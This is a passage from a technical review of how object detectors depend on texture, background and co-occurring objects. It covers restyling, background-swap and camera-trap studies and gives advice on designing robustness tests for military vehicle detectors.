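The table shows the percentage of their original average precision that models kept, averaged across model families. The zero-strength column shows the effect of image damage without any new texture.

| Part restyled | Objects scored | Zero strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | all | 58 | 18 |
| Whole image | small | 19 | 4 |
| Whole image | large | 78 | 28 |
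| Objects only | all | 72 | 47 |
| Objects only | medium | 70 | 48 |
| Objects only | large | 87 | 56 |
| Background only | small | 63 | 63 |
| Background only | large | 96 | 101 |

Much of the loss comes from damage the program does to the image. Passing whole photographs through it at zero strength, with no painting, cut the average score by 42 per cent and the score on small objects by 81 per cent. A tester who skipped this run would have attributed all of that loss to texture.

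Large objects give the clearest evidence of reliance on texture. When only the objects were restyled, the models kept 87 per cent of their score on large objects at zero strength and 56 per cent at full strength. Restyling only the background barely changed their score on large objects.

On small objects, by contrast, restyling only the background lowered the score by 37 per cent, which Theodoridis and colleagues read as a sign that models use context to find small objects. However, the whole loss was already present at zero strength, so the painted texture added nothing to it. Blurred or altered edges right next to the object could explain the loss as well as an unfamiliar background could. Restyling also leaves the scene itself the same, so this part of the experiment doesn't show how a detector would do in a different scene.

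In the set where only the objects change, each object is a patch of painting, cut out along its outline, in an ordinary photograph, so a person would easily spot it. None of the models made full use of this contrast. They used the outline to some degree, since they kept 56 per cent of their score on large objects when only the objects changed, compared with 28 per cent when the whole picture did. The researchers used salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white specks) to test whether the smaller painted area explained this difference, and rejected that explanation.

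### Which designs lost least

The researchers compared the families using the same 50-layer ResNet as the base network wherever they could. YOLACT++ lost the least accuracy overall, while SOTR and SOLOv2 did best on medium and large objects. YOLACT++ builds a set of mask templates for the whole image and combines them for each object. SOTR and SOLOv2 predict masks directly and derive the boxes from them. Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that proposes boxes first, lost more. The box proposals may not be the cause, because DETR doesn't use them and lost the most, although it was not designed mainly for segmentation. BMask and BCNet, which add components for handling object boundaries, did no better than Mask R-CNN.

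Deformable convolutions, which shift the points that a filter samples to suit the input, reduced the losses wherever the researchers could compare them. YOLACT++ includes them as standard, so some of its lead may come from these filters rather than from the way it builds masks. Deeper base networks also helped, though on small objects they often lost more than shallower ones. Swin transformers generally lost less than convolutional networks of similar complexity.

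Longer training, data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and pre-training had little or no effect on robustness. Models that started from ImageNet labels did about as well as models that started from self-supervised training, which uses no labels. The most robust combination started from random weights and used an augmentation that rescales the training images over a wide range. Geirhos and colleagues had attributed the texture bias of classifiers to ImageNet, but these results give no sign that starting from ImageNet makes a detector worse. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the design of the model probably matters more, but they can't rule out the training data, because every model finished its training on COCO, where texture may be as useful as in ImageNet.

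This ranking is a poor basis for choosing a detector. The newest designs in it date from 2021. The scores are for masks, so a model that finds a restyled car but traces its edge badly loses points, even though the exact edge doesn't matter to someone who only needs a box. The shares are also relative to each model's own score on ordinary photographs, so a model can keep a larger share than another and still score lower in both conditions. For example, if one model falls from 50 to 25 and another from 36 to 21, the second keeps the larger share but has the lower score both times.

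### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Few newer texture tests of detectors seem to exist, and recent benchmarks of this type mostly cover other tasks. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) covers classification and segmentation, and *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) covers semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel but does not distinguish individual vehicles.

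*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) reports the nearest recent result for vehicles. A detector trained only on uncamouflaged vehicles had a mean average precision of 86.6 on uncamouflaged test vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage and netting caused the largest drops, and multi-spectral camouflage, which works against several kinds of sensor, caused a smaller one. When the researchers added synthetic camouflage to a quarter of the training images, the score on uncamouflaged vehicles stayed about the same, between 85.6 and 87.7.

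Branches and nets cover the hull and break up its outline as well as hiding its texture, so the drop of about 30 points does not measure reliance on texture alone. According to *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026), modern coatings, nets and insulation can suppress a vehicle's heat signature and structural edges as well as its texture. A detector that relied only on shape might have lost as much.

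Training a detector to use shape does not always improve it. *Shape-biased Texture Agnostic Representations for Improved Textureless and Metallic Object Detection* (2024) tested this training on two sets of images of industrial parts, which have little surface texture. It helped in most cases. On the metal parts in one set, ITODD, it raised the score of Faster R-CNN by 11.37 per cent but lowered that of RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, by 7.91 per cent. When the augmentation was also tuned, the same training raised RetinaNet's score by 6.51 per cent.

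### Tyres on Russian bombers

In 2023, satellite images of Engels-2, a Russian air base, showed bombers with tyres laid across their upper surfaces. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* reported at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 aircraft covered this way.

Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said at a September 2024 event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank, that when a plane seen from above has tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (CSIS transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024). In that passage she did not name Russia, explain why anyone had put the tyres there, or give a detection rate.

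News reports went further. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents her remark as US military confirmation of the tyres' purpose. Oleniak (2024), in *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires*, attributes to her an account of what the Russians believed. An anonymous NATO military official gave CNN a different explanation, in a report that ABC 17 News carried. The official said the alliance believed the tyres were "meant to protect against drones" but did not know whether they would have any effect. In the same report, Steffan Watkins, a researcher who tracks aircraft, suggested that tyres could stop fragments from an explosion above the plane.

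The War Zone based its explanation on the tyres appearing soon after Ukraine announced that it had adapted its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. A Ukrainian official told the outlet that the missile finds its target by comparing an infrared view with a stored image. Tyres could break up the aircraft's infrared silhouette and spoil the match. This may well be the reason, but matching against a stored image does not require a neural network, so the tyres would be weak evidence about whether trained detectors rely on an object's surface.

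No official has published detection rates for the same aircraft with and without tyres, so Moore's remark is the only evidence here of an effect on computer-vision models. Her main concern was how long it takes to update a model. If users need six months to retrain it to recognise planes with tyres, the other side can put something else on the wings the next day. A test result for one covering may become outdated just as quickly.

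### Choosing how to change the surface

Digital restyling is the cheapest option, and it keeps the vehicle, pose and scene identical. Its main source of error is damage to the image, so a tester should also run the images through the program at zero strength. Suppose a detector finds 180 of 200 vehicles in the original images, 150 after the zero-strength run and 120 at full strength. Without the zero-strength run, the tester would attribute all 60 extra misses to the new surface, although 30 of them come from the editing. For distant vehicles, the damage may be so large that the test can't measure the effect of texture.

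Paintings are also a poor substitute for camouflage. A detector might miss a truck that looks like a watercolour but detect one in any paint scheme an army uses, so the styles should come from real paint schemes. A computer-generated scene would avoid the editing damage, because the tester can change a 3D model's surface directly, but the test would use artificial images.

Repainting real vehicles tests the actual paint with the actual sensor, but the light and the ground may change before the new paint dries. Parking vehicles with the old and new paint side by side and then swapping their places removes most of the error from these changes, though differences between the vehicles remain. Nets and tyres need their own entry in the test record because they can change the outline and heat signature as well as the surface.

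Natural variants are photographs of vehicles that already differ in paint, wear or markings. A tester may be able to collect many of these real images, but paint tends to correlate with other conditions. If most sand-coloured tanks in the collection stand on sand, the comparison mixes the effect of the paint with that of the terrain. Theodoridis and colleagues chose restyling partly because natural photographs do not show the same object in the same pose with different textures.

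A tester could combine these methods by restyling images with many paint schemes, subtracting the zero-strength loss, and then repainting vehicles in the two or three schemes that reduce detections the most. The detection rate on those vehicles will probably be lower than for a typical scheme, because the tester chose difficult ones, so the test also needs a few schemes chosen at random.

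## Replacing the background behind the object

Restyling a background keeps the scene the same. To test whether a detector that finds a tank in a forest would also find it on sand, a tester has to replace the scene. In a background swap, a program cuts the object out of its photograph and pastes it, unchanged, into another. If the detector misses the pasted object, the cause could be the new scene or the cutting and pasting, and a good experiment has to tell the two apart.

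### Swaps with classifiers

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran the classic background-replacement experiment on classifiers. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and insect, with 450 test pictures each, and used a program to separate objects from their surroundings. In one set, a strip of background covers the object's box, leaving only background. In another, called Mixed-Same, each object sits on the background of another picture of its own class, such as an insect on another insect's leaf. In a third, Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a picture of a randomly chosen class.

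Both mixed sets contain the same rough edges and other traces of pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them, which the researchers call the background gap, mostly reflects the backgrounds. The table gives the percentage of pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Random guessing would get 11 per cent.

| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine classes only |
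|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |
| Object on a background of its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background of a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 |

Across all designs, the gap was 6 to 14 points for models trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for models trained on the nine classes. Neither the number of classes nor the amount of training data explained much of the difference.

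The ImageNet model lost 19.9 points between ordinary photographs and random backgrounds, but it had already lost 13.9 of those on Mixed-Same, the control with backgrounds of the right class. Without that control, the background would have looked more than three times as important as it was.

Averages also hide how much individual backgrounds differ. In the worst case, when the researchers searched for the most misleading background for each object, they found one that made the classifier give the background's class instead of the object's for 87.5 per cent of objects. One insect background made a classifier answer "insect" for 52 per cent of non-insect objects, while most insect backgrounds rarely did so. A test that uses only one picture of each kind of scene could well use an unusually easy or hard one.

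Training on Mixed-Rand pictures, where the background is unrelated to the label, removed most of the dependence on backgrounds. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by 17.3 points, and accuracy on pictures with no object fell to about 15 per cent, close to guessing. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell somewhat.

Vision-language models still show some dependence on background, even though they learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022), CLIP recognised waterbirds 88.3 per cent of the time on water and 70.1 per cent on land. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) repeated the experiment on versions of CLIP and SigLIP with 23,176 composite pictures, keeping each bird's position and size fixed. Moving birds from their usual type of background to the other type lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons.

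The 2026 study also swapped backgrounds within a type, for example one land scene for another. Changing the type moved the model's score for its original answer 1.4 to 1.9 times as much, so a swap within a type still had more than half the effect. If vehicle detectors behave similarly, much of the background's effect will lie within a single factor level such as "woodland".

### Scoring how well an object and a scene go together

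Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tested detectors on images with swapped backgrounds. They took the background scenes from Places365, which has about 1.8 million photographs sorted into 365 kinds of place. To compare detection across pairings from odd to typical, they needed a measure of how strongly each object is associated with each kind of place.

To get it, they ran YOLO-World, a detector that looks for objects from a list of names, over the whole collection and noted which of the 80 COCO classes appeared in each picture. From these counts they calculated normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) for every object $o$ and scene type $s$:

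$$\text{NPMI}(o,s) = \frac{\log_2 \dfrac{P(o,s)}{P(o)\,P(s)}}{-\log_2 P(o,s)}$$

$P(o)$ is the share of pictures that contain the object, $P(s)$ the share that show the scene type, and $P(o,s)$ the share that do both. The fraction in the numerator compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. The denominator scales the result to run from −1 (never together) through 0 (no association) to 1 (always together).

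Suppose 10 per cent of pictures show a truck, 5 per cent show a farmyard, and 2 per cent show both. If trucks and farmyards appeared independently, only 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent, would show both. The actual share is four times that, so the numerator of the NPMI is $\log_2 4 = 2$. The denominator is $-\log_2 0.02$, about 5.64, which gives an NPMI of about 0.35. If only 0.1 per cent of pictures showed both, the NPMI would be about −0.23. In the Places365 data, pizza has an NPMI of 0.87 with "pizzeria" and −0.18 with "zen garden".

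NPMI measures how often things occur together, not whether a composite looks realistic. Any errors YOLO-World makes also affect the scores. If it tends to miss trucks in odd places, those pairings will look rarer than they are. When the researchers recalculated the scores from the output of each detector they tested, the correlation with the original scores was between 0.68 and 0.78, so the ordering is similar but not identical.

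### Five detectors on new scenes

The main experiment used 1,079 COCO photographs, each containing a single labelled object from one of 30 classes, including cars, trucks, boats, animals and furniture. For each object, the program picked 30 scenes spread along the NPMI scale and pasted the object into each one. The researchers used only scenes in which they detected no other objects. They counted a box only if its confidence was at least 0.25.

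The table compares results on the new scenes with results on the original photographs. The last column gives the share of original average precision that each detector kept, averaged along the NPMI scale.

| Detector | Type | Missed detections | False alarms | Average precision kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | two-stage | +227% | −42% | 89% |
| YOLO26M | one-stage | +159% | −48% | 93% |
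| Deformable DETR | transformer | +90% | −61% | 81% |
| RF-DETR-L | transformer | +184% | −53% | 78% |
| D-FINE-L | transformer | +152% | −33% | 87% |

All five detectors missed more objects in the new scenes. Misses rose less, by 24 to 72 per cent, when the researchers swapped the backgrounds of pictures with several objects and scored one object picked at random.

Some of the fall in false alarms probably came from the test design, because empty scenes contain little that a detector could mistake for an object, while ordinary photographs contain many things that people didn't label. The fall is therefore less informative about real woods, where a detector could mistake log piles or wrecked cars for its targets.

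The percentage increases in misses also need care, because they depend on how many objects a detector missed to begin with. Suppose a detector misses 5 of 100 objects in the original photographs. A rise of 227 per cent takes that to about 16, so it finds 84 objects instead of 95, or 88 per cent as many. That is close to the 89 per cent of average precision that Faster R-CNN kept, so the rise in misses and the drop in average precision could describe nearly the same change.

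The average rise also depends on which scenes are included. The headline figures give each stretch of the NPMI scale equal weight, so rare, extreme pairings affect them strongly. As a check, Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted the scenes by a simpler measure, the raw frequency of each pairing. The average rise in misses was then only 19 per cent for Faster R-CNN and 23 per cent for RF-DETR, and the other three detectors missed 2 to 15 per cent fewer objects than in the original photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues describe the effect as robust to the choice of measure, but the results for those three detectors contradict this.

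Another check sorted scenes by how closely the spelling of their names matched that of the object's name, which has nothing to do with what the pictures show. Misses rose by 40 to 126 per cent. Because this method picks scenes more or less at random, the result is probably a better guide than the headline figures to the effect of a random change of scene.

Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025) provide independent evidence in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*. They trained detectors on Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes, and pasted the cars, people and other labelled objects from its validation pictures onto random backgrounds. The mean average precision of a detector with a ResNet-50 base fell from 65.4 to 43.1. A version that kept object and background apart in an early layer of the network fell less, from 73.6 to 59.8. However, even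 when running on new pictures, it needed an exact outline of every object, which a detector in the field would not have. Outlines about 10 per cent too large cut its score on ordinary pictures from 73.6 to 65.6. The experiment did not control for the effect of pasting itself, so the background may not account for all of the drop.

### Lost boxes and low scores

A detector can miss an object in two ways. It may draw a box in the right place but give it a confidence of 0.2 when the threshold is 0.25, or it may produce no suitable box at all. An operator who accepts more false alarms can recover the first kind of miss by lowering the threshold, but no setting will recover the second.

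Zlotnikov and colleagues separated the two by looking for candidate boxes, which overlap the true box by at least 0.5 and have a confidence of at least 0.01. They divided the object and scene pairs into fifths by NPMI. The middle column below gives the change in the share of objects with a candidate box. The last column gives the change in the best candidate's confidence, for objects that had a candidate in both the original and the new scene.

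| NPMI of object and scene | Objects with a candidate box | Confidence of the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In every fifth, the detectors lost candidate boxes at a much higher rate than the remaining boxes lost confidence. Consistent with this, lowering the confidence threshold almost to zero recovered some of the missed objects but left a substantial gap.

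The comparison exaggerates the contrast, though, because the confidence column leaves out every object that lost its box, and those objects' scores are likely to have fallen most. A box whose confidence fell from 0.6 to 0.005 would count as lost and not affect that column. The results show that, for many objects, the output contained nothing for an operator to recover, but the network may still have formed a candidate internally.

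### Why the typical scenes were not the easiest

The detectors did best at middling compatibility, where the object appears in the scene about as often as chance would predict, and worse at both extremes. If they simply relied on context, they should have done best where object and scene most often occur together.

Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that an odd scene gives a detector no supporting evidence, while a highly typical scene creates narrow expectations about lighting, size and position that a pasted object often fails to meet. The second half of this explanation doesn't fit their other result so well. They also scored 36,335 objects in unmodified COCO photographs, using a classifier to label the scenes, and found a weaker form of the same pattern. Compared with the middle fifth, detectors missed 29 to 66 per cent more objects in the least compatible fifth and 8 to 23 per cent more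 in the most compatible. Mismatched lighting can't be the reason, because nothing had been pasted into these photographs.

A simpler possible explanation is crowding, since the places most typical of an object often contain many of them. Books in a library and bottles in a bar are often small, packed together and partly hidden, which makes them hard to detect whatever the background. The comparison of unmodified photographs can't rule this out, because each fifth contains different objects. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because the drop at the typical end of the scale remains when the background is swapped and the object stays the same.

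Classifiers give a different curve. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted ImageNet objects onto backgrounds at graded distances from the object's class and tested 35 models. Accuracy fell steadily, by 9 to 19 points from the closest backgrounds to the furthest, with no peak in the middle. They counted two classes as close if ten trained classifiers had similar final-layer weights for them. The curve changed shape when they instead took distances from a language model's text representations or a dictionary hierarchy. On some backgrounds, mostly scenes showing people's surroundings, accuracy rose with distance.

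There is no agreed scale for how unfamiliar a scene is, and the measured relationship between unfamiliarity and detector performance depends on the scale used. The terrain that looks oddest to a person, or the terrain with the lowest NPMI, may not be the hardest for a detector.

### Seams, shadows and other traces of pasting

A pasted object may have a hard edge, a fringe of its old background, or the wrong brightness. Any of these could cause a detector to miss it, even if the detector would have found a real object in the same place.

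Zlotnikov and colleagues checked this by running the whole single-object experiment five times with different blending. The crudest version just copied the object across. Later versions shaved a pixel off its edge to remove the fringe, softened the outline, adjusted the object's brightness by up to 15 per cent to match the new scene, and blurred it slightly. The strongest version did all of this more aggressively. The number of misses varied with the blending, but the curve along the NPMI scale had roughly the same shape in every version.

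That makes seams an unlikely explanation for the curve. It is weaker evidence about the size of the drop, because all five versions still paste the object into a new scene without adding a shadow or turning the object to match the scene's perspective. A truck without a shadow can seem to float above the ground.

As a partial control, the researchers also moved objects to another spot in their own photograph and used a program to fill in the background left behind. Misses rose by 16 per cent on average, and by 41 per cent for Faster R-CNN, the most affected detector. Moving objects to new scenes raised misses by an average of 162 per cent. The two experiments used different pictures, so the comparison isn't exact, but cutting and moving the object seems to account for only a small part of that increase. A direct equivalent of Mixed-Same, with each object pasted into another scene of the same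 kind, would have been a better control.

### Training on swapped images

Zlotnikov and colleagues also retrained YOLO26M on the 118,000 COCO training photographs plus about 11,000 altered ones. When the altered photographs had swapped backgrounds, the detector missed 0.101 objects per picture on ordinary test photographs, 18 per cent fewer than the 0.123 it missed without them. On swapped scenes, the share of average precision it retained rose from 0.346 to 0.385.

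Filling the background with blurry noise cut misses on ordinary photographs by 22 per cent. This gain is real but modest, and it probably isn't specific to backgrounds, since adding shrunken objects cut misses by 21 per cent. The retrained detectors also produced 22 to 36 per cent more boxes per picture, and the results for ordinary photographs don't include false alarms, so some of the gain may come from reporting more boxes.

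Two other numbers in the paper are questionable. The paper reports that background swaps give an 11.3-point advantage on the other kinds of alteration, but it averages over four alterations for that result and over five for the baseline. The fifth is the background swaps, on which every model does badly. Over the same four alterations, the advantage is less than one point. The baseline also kept only 0.346 of its average precision on swapped scenes, while the same design kept 0.93 in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

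### Companion objects

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, tested how objects in a picture affect each other's detection. They cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at different positions in a picture of a living room. At many positions a Faster R-CNN detector failed to report the elephant, and at one it labeled the elephant a chair. Adding the elephant also caused the detector to miss a cup and some books it had previously detected, and to change its label for a chair to couch.

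The researchers measured this side effect in 29 pictures by moving a pasted object in small steps and comparing the boxes on the original objects before and after. Under a fairly loose matching standard, the pasted object disturbed the original detections at 20.6 per cent of positions. Among positions where it covered none of the original boxes, the figure was 4.5 per cent. Most of the disturbance therefore came from the pasted object covering the original ones, although it had some effect even without overlapping them.

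An object's surroundings can affect its label. In one example, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When the researchers also blanked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog". The researchers acknowledge that abrupt outlines may be unlike anything in the training pictures. Pasting an object may also create combinations absent from the training set, so they also copied objects within a single picture. Detections still changed, but the copies still had abrupt outlines.

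Ordinary photographs, without any pasting, show how objects that often appear together affect a classifier's scores. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) uses a version of COCO in which skis appear with a person in 2,209 images and without one in 29. To measure how much a classifier's score for an object depends on a companion object, the paper divides the average score when the companion is present by the average score when it is absent. If the classifier gives "ski" an average probability of 0.8 with a person present and 0.2 without one, the ratio is 4.

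For the 20 classes with the strongest dependence, the classifier's mean average precision was 66.2 on images with the companion and 24.5 on images without it. Missing context explains only part of this gap. Skis without a skier may be leaning against a wall or lying in a shed, seen from an unusual angle. Average precision also tends to be lower when few of the test images contain the object. But the images are real photographs, so pasting did not contribute to the gap.

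A military detector could learn the same dependence if tanks in its training pictures usually travel in columns or stand beside fuel trucks. A lone tank would then be harder to find, and a fuel truck might cause false alarms. Recording which other vehicles are in view takes almost no effort.

### When the background is good evidence

Using the background isn't always a mistake. When Singh and colleagues removed every training image in which an object appeared with its companion, average precision rose from 24.5 to 28.4 on images without the companion but fell from 66.2 to 28.7 on images with it. The removed images contained most of the examples, and the companions in them were useful. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use backgrounds, and may need them when an object is blurred or distorted.

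A little probability shows when the background helps. Let $x$ be what the patch containing the object looks like and $s$ the scene around it. If the look of the patch depends only on whether it holds a tank, then

$$\frac{P(\text{tank}\mid x,s)}{P(\text{no tank}\mid x,s)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{tank})}{P(x\mid \text{no tank})}\times\frac{P(\text{tank}\mid s)}{P(\text{no tank}\mid s)}$$

Take a distant, blurry shape that is 20 times as likely to come from a tank as from anything else. Suppose that, in the training data, one such patch in about 50 at the edge of a wood held a tank, but only one in 1,000 on open sand. The odds are then 20/50 at the edge of the wood, a probability of about 0.29, and 20/1,000 on sand, a probability of about 0.02. With a threshold of 0.25, the detector reports the first tank and not the second, although the two patches are identical. (The numbers are invented, and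 a network doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but cross-entropy training pushes its scores towards such probabilities.)

If tanks are that rare on sand where the detector will operate, the detector is right to ignore the second patch, because doing so avoids many false alarms. It makes mistakes when the odds change and it keeps using the old ones. When the shape is clear enough to be 100,000 times as likely to come from a tank as from something else, the scene has little effect in either place, so context should matter most for small, blurred or hidden targets.

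*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (2025) combines a prediction from the object alone with one from the whole image. It separates test sets in which the background typically helps from those in which it misleads or has shifted. Vision-language models differ in whether the background helps them. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), LLaVA named 71 per cent of objects correctly with the background masked and 62 per cent with it visible, while InternVL did better with the background visible.

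Whether context is legitimate evidence therefore depends less on the network than on whether the link between object and scene will hold in use. Ships will still be on water. A tank's crew, however, chooses where to park and would gain from picking places where the detector is least likely to find the tank. An opponent who learned which places those were could use them deliberately. Reliance on the scene is thus a greater concern when testing detectors for military targets than when testing detectors for counting cows.

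### Running a swap test

Swapping backgrounds takes little enough work that a tester can put every target into many scenes. For each level of terrain, the set should include many different photographs, because single backgrounds vary so much, and should mix scenes like those in the training data with scenes unlike them. The program should keep the target's size in pixels constant. In tests by Zlotnikov and colleagues, shrinking objects in their own photographs raised misses by an average of 106 per cent. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) placed the same kind of object at random points on the road and found regions where the detector, Grounding DINO, consistently overlooked it. Each target should therefore appear at several plausible places in a scene, standing on the ground.

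Each target also needs a control picture, in which the same program pastes it into a different scene of its original kind. Suppose a detector finds 180 of 200 woodland vehicles in the control pictures and 150 on sand. Suppose also that it misses 36 on sand that it found in the controls, and finds 6 on sand that it missed in the controls. Its detection rate fell by 15 points, with a 95 per cent margin of about 6 points either way. That margin assumes a different sand photograph for each vehicle. If all 200 vehicles share one photograph, the result applies to that photograph and is only weak evidence about sand in general.

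For every vehicle that the detector missed, the tester should check its output again at a threshold of 0.01 for a box around the vehicle. If most of the 36 lost vehicles have one, a lower threshold on sand may help, and the tester can measure how many false alarms it adds. If none do, the detector probably needs new training images. The tester should also run the detector on every scene without a target, including scenes with wrecks, sheds and log piles, to count the false alarms that the terrain produces by itself.

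The report should give missed detections as counts at the threshold the users will actually set, for example "20 of 200 in the control scenes, 50 of 200 on sand", with the false alarms beside them. Average precision can't replace these counts, because it can rise even when the detector misses more objects. Suppose a test has ten tanks, and in woodland the detector's most confident box is a false alarm, followed by correct boxes on nine of the tanks. Precision at the correct boxes runs 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, up to 9/10, and average precision is 0.71. On sand, the detector finds eight tanks with no false alarms, and average precision is 0.80, although it missed two tanks instead of one. For a crew that relies on the detector for warning, the second missed tank may matter more than the false alarm that disappeared.

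Average precision also combines results from every confidence threshold, while users will run the detector at only one. Percentage increases should be reported with the counts, since "misses up 150 per cent" can mean a rise from 2 to 5 or from 20 to 50.

The last step is to check a few results with real vehicles. The tester could pick some scene types where the swap caused many lost detections and some where it caused few, then drive the same vehicles into similar places. If the real detection rates differ in the same direction, the other swaps are probably a fair guide to which scenes deserve field runs. If they don't, the pasting may have caused the lost detections, rather than the new backgrounds.

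## Testing at places the model has not seen: camera traps

When a detector misses objects after a background swap, the pasting may have caused the misses rather than the new scene. Wildlife biologists have many camera-trap photographs that avoid this problem. A camera trap stays in one spot and takes a picture whenever heat or movement triggers it. Its background hardly changes between pictures, and no photographer waits for good light or centers the animal. The same species walk past many cameras in a region, so researchers can train a model on pictures from some places and test it on the same species at others without pasting anything.

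Military test data has much the same structure as camera-trap data. Vehicles drive repeatedly past a few sensors on a few ranges, and pictures from the same range look alike.

### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Beery and colleagues randomly chose 20 locations in the American Southwest from a collection covering 140 camera locations. These 20 gave 57,868 images, some empty and the rest showing 15 classes of animal, such as coyote, bobcat and bird. Staying within one region kept the species and vegetation fairly consistent.

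The researchers used ten locations as training sites, nine as new sites for testing and one as a new site for validation, which means checking the model's progress during training. At the ten training sites, they trained on pictures from even days, apart from 5 per cent kept for validation, and tested on pictures from odd days. A test picture from a training site therefore has a familiar background but comes from a different day. They alternated the days because splitting the data at a single date had put different seasons in the training and test sets, and the changes in vegetation and animals made the test harder. This gave 13,553 training images, 15,827 test images from the training sites and 23,275 from the new ones.

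They trained one classifier on whole pictures and another on crops, using boxes that online workers had drawn around the animals. They also trained a Faster R-CNN detector to draw the boxes. Each time a camera is triggered, it takes a sequence of one to five frames, about a second apart, so they scored both single frames and whole sequences. Their main rule for scoring a sequence counts only the model's most confident answer across all the frames.

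The classifier rows in the table give the percentage of wrong labels. The detector rows give 100 minus the mean average precision, so lower is better in every row.

| Test | Training sites | New sites | New sites divided by training sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, whole image | 19.1 | 41.0 | 2.2 |
| Classifier, animal crop | 8.1 | 19.6 | 2.4 |
| Classifier, animal crop, sequence | 7.1 | 15.8 | 2.2 |
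| Detector, single frame | 22.9 | 29.8 | 1.3 |
| Detector, sequence | 15.2 | 15.9 | 1.0 |

The whole-image classifier got about one in five images wrong at locations in its training data and two in five wrong at new locations. These figures exclude empty frames, but a version that also had to recognise empty frames had similar error rates (20.8 and 41.1 per cent).

Adding more images from the same training sites barely improved the crop classifier's accuracy at new sites. Accuracy was 80.6 per cent with a quarter of the images from each training site, 83.0 per cent with half and 83.4 per cent with all of them. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expected that a much larger number would narrow the gap between new and training sites. They estimated that a species needs about 20 times as many training examples to reach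 the same error at new sites as at training sites (10,000 rather than 500). This estimate is rough because the lines it is based on fit the data poorly.

The detector lost much less accuracy at new places than the classifiers did, probably in part because its negative examples included the bushes and rocks beside the animals. Starting from weights trained on COCO, which shows a great variety of scenes, probably helped too. On sequences, the gap between familiar and new places almost disappeared, probably because an animal that is blurred or hidden in one frame is often clear in the next. A tester whose sensor records a vehicle for several seconds should report the result for each pass as well as for each frame. For a system that has to act on a single picture, the single-frame result is the relevant one.

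The sequence score uses only the best box, though, so it shows little about false alarms. When Beery and colleagues lowered the threshold far enough to find 95 per cent of the animals, only 1 per cent of the boxes were correct.

### What is left after cropping

Cropping more than halved the classifier's error at both training sites and new sites. The gap in error between them shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the error at new sites was still more than twice the error at training sites. Part of the improvement comes from enlarging the animal, which helps at any site regardless of background. The classifier shrinks every input to 299 pixels across, so a distant animal in a whole picture can lose most of its detail, while a crop gives it the full width.

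A crop still contains some background around the animal's legs and back. In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, Vyskočil and Picek (2024) blanked out everything except the animal using Segment Anything, a general model that traces the outline of whatever is in a box. They tested three newer classifiers on the validation pictures from the same 20 cameras. Accuracy was lower at the new site than at the training sites by 23 to 33 points with whole images, 10 to 15 points with crops, and 11 to 17 points with the background blanked out.

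Blanking out the background did not narrow the gap any more than cropping did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the new site in the validation set is a single camera. Segment Anything also often failed on infrared pictures and small animals, so some of the blanked-out pictures had probably lost parts of the animal.

Still, the results fit the view that a change of place alters much more than the background. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks in which the test data differ from the training data, lists what varies between the camera traps in its iWildCam part: lighting, colour, camera angle, background, vegetation and how common each animal is. In the 20-camera data, some cameras use infrared at night and others use a white flash, so the same bobcat can look quite different at two sites even with identical vegetation. The animals' positions vary too. A camera beside a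 trail might mostly photograph animals from the side, while one at a water hole photographs them head-on. At one new site, the crop classifier labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84.

Like a camera-trap site, a military test range has its own trees and soil, viewing distance, sun angle and sensor settings, and a road that makes every vehicle pass at the same angle. If a detector does worse at a new range, the drop alone doesn't show which of these caused it. Swapping the background can isolate the effect of the scenery, but it requires pasting vehicles into new scenes. Testing at a new site changes all these factors together, as real use would.

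### Harder sites and a different continent

The new sites may also be harder, with more night pictures or more distant animals. A model that has not trained at any of the 20 sites can help check this, since all of them are new to it.

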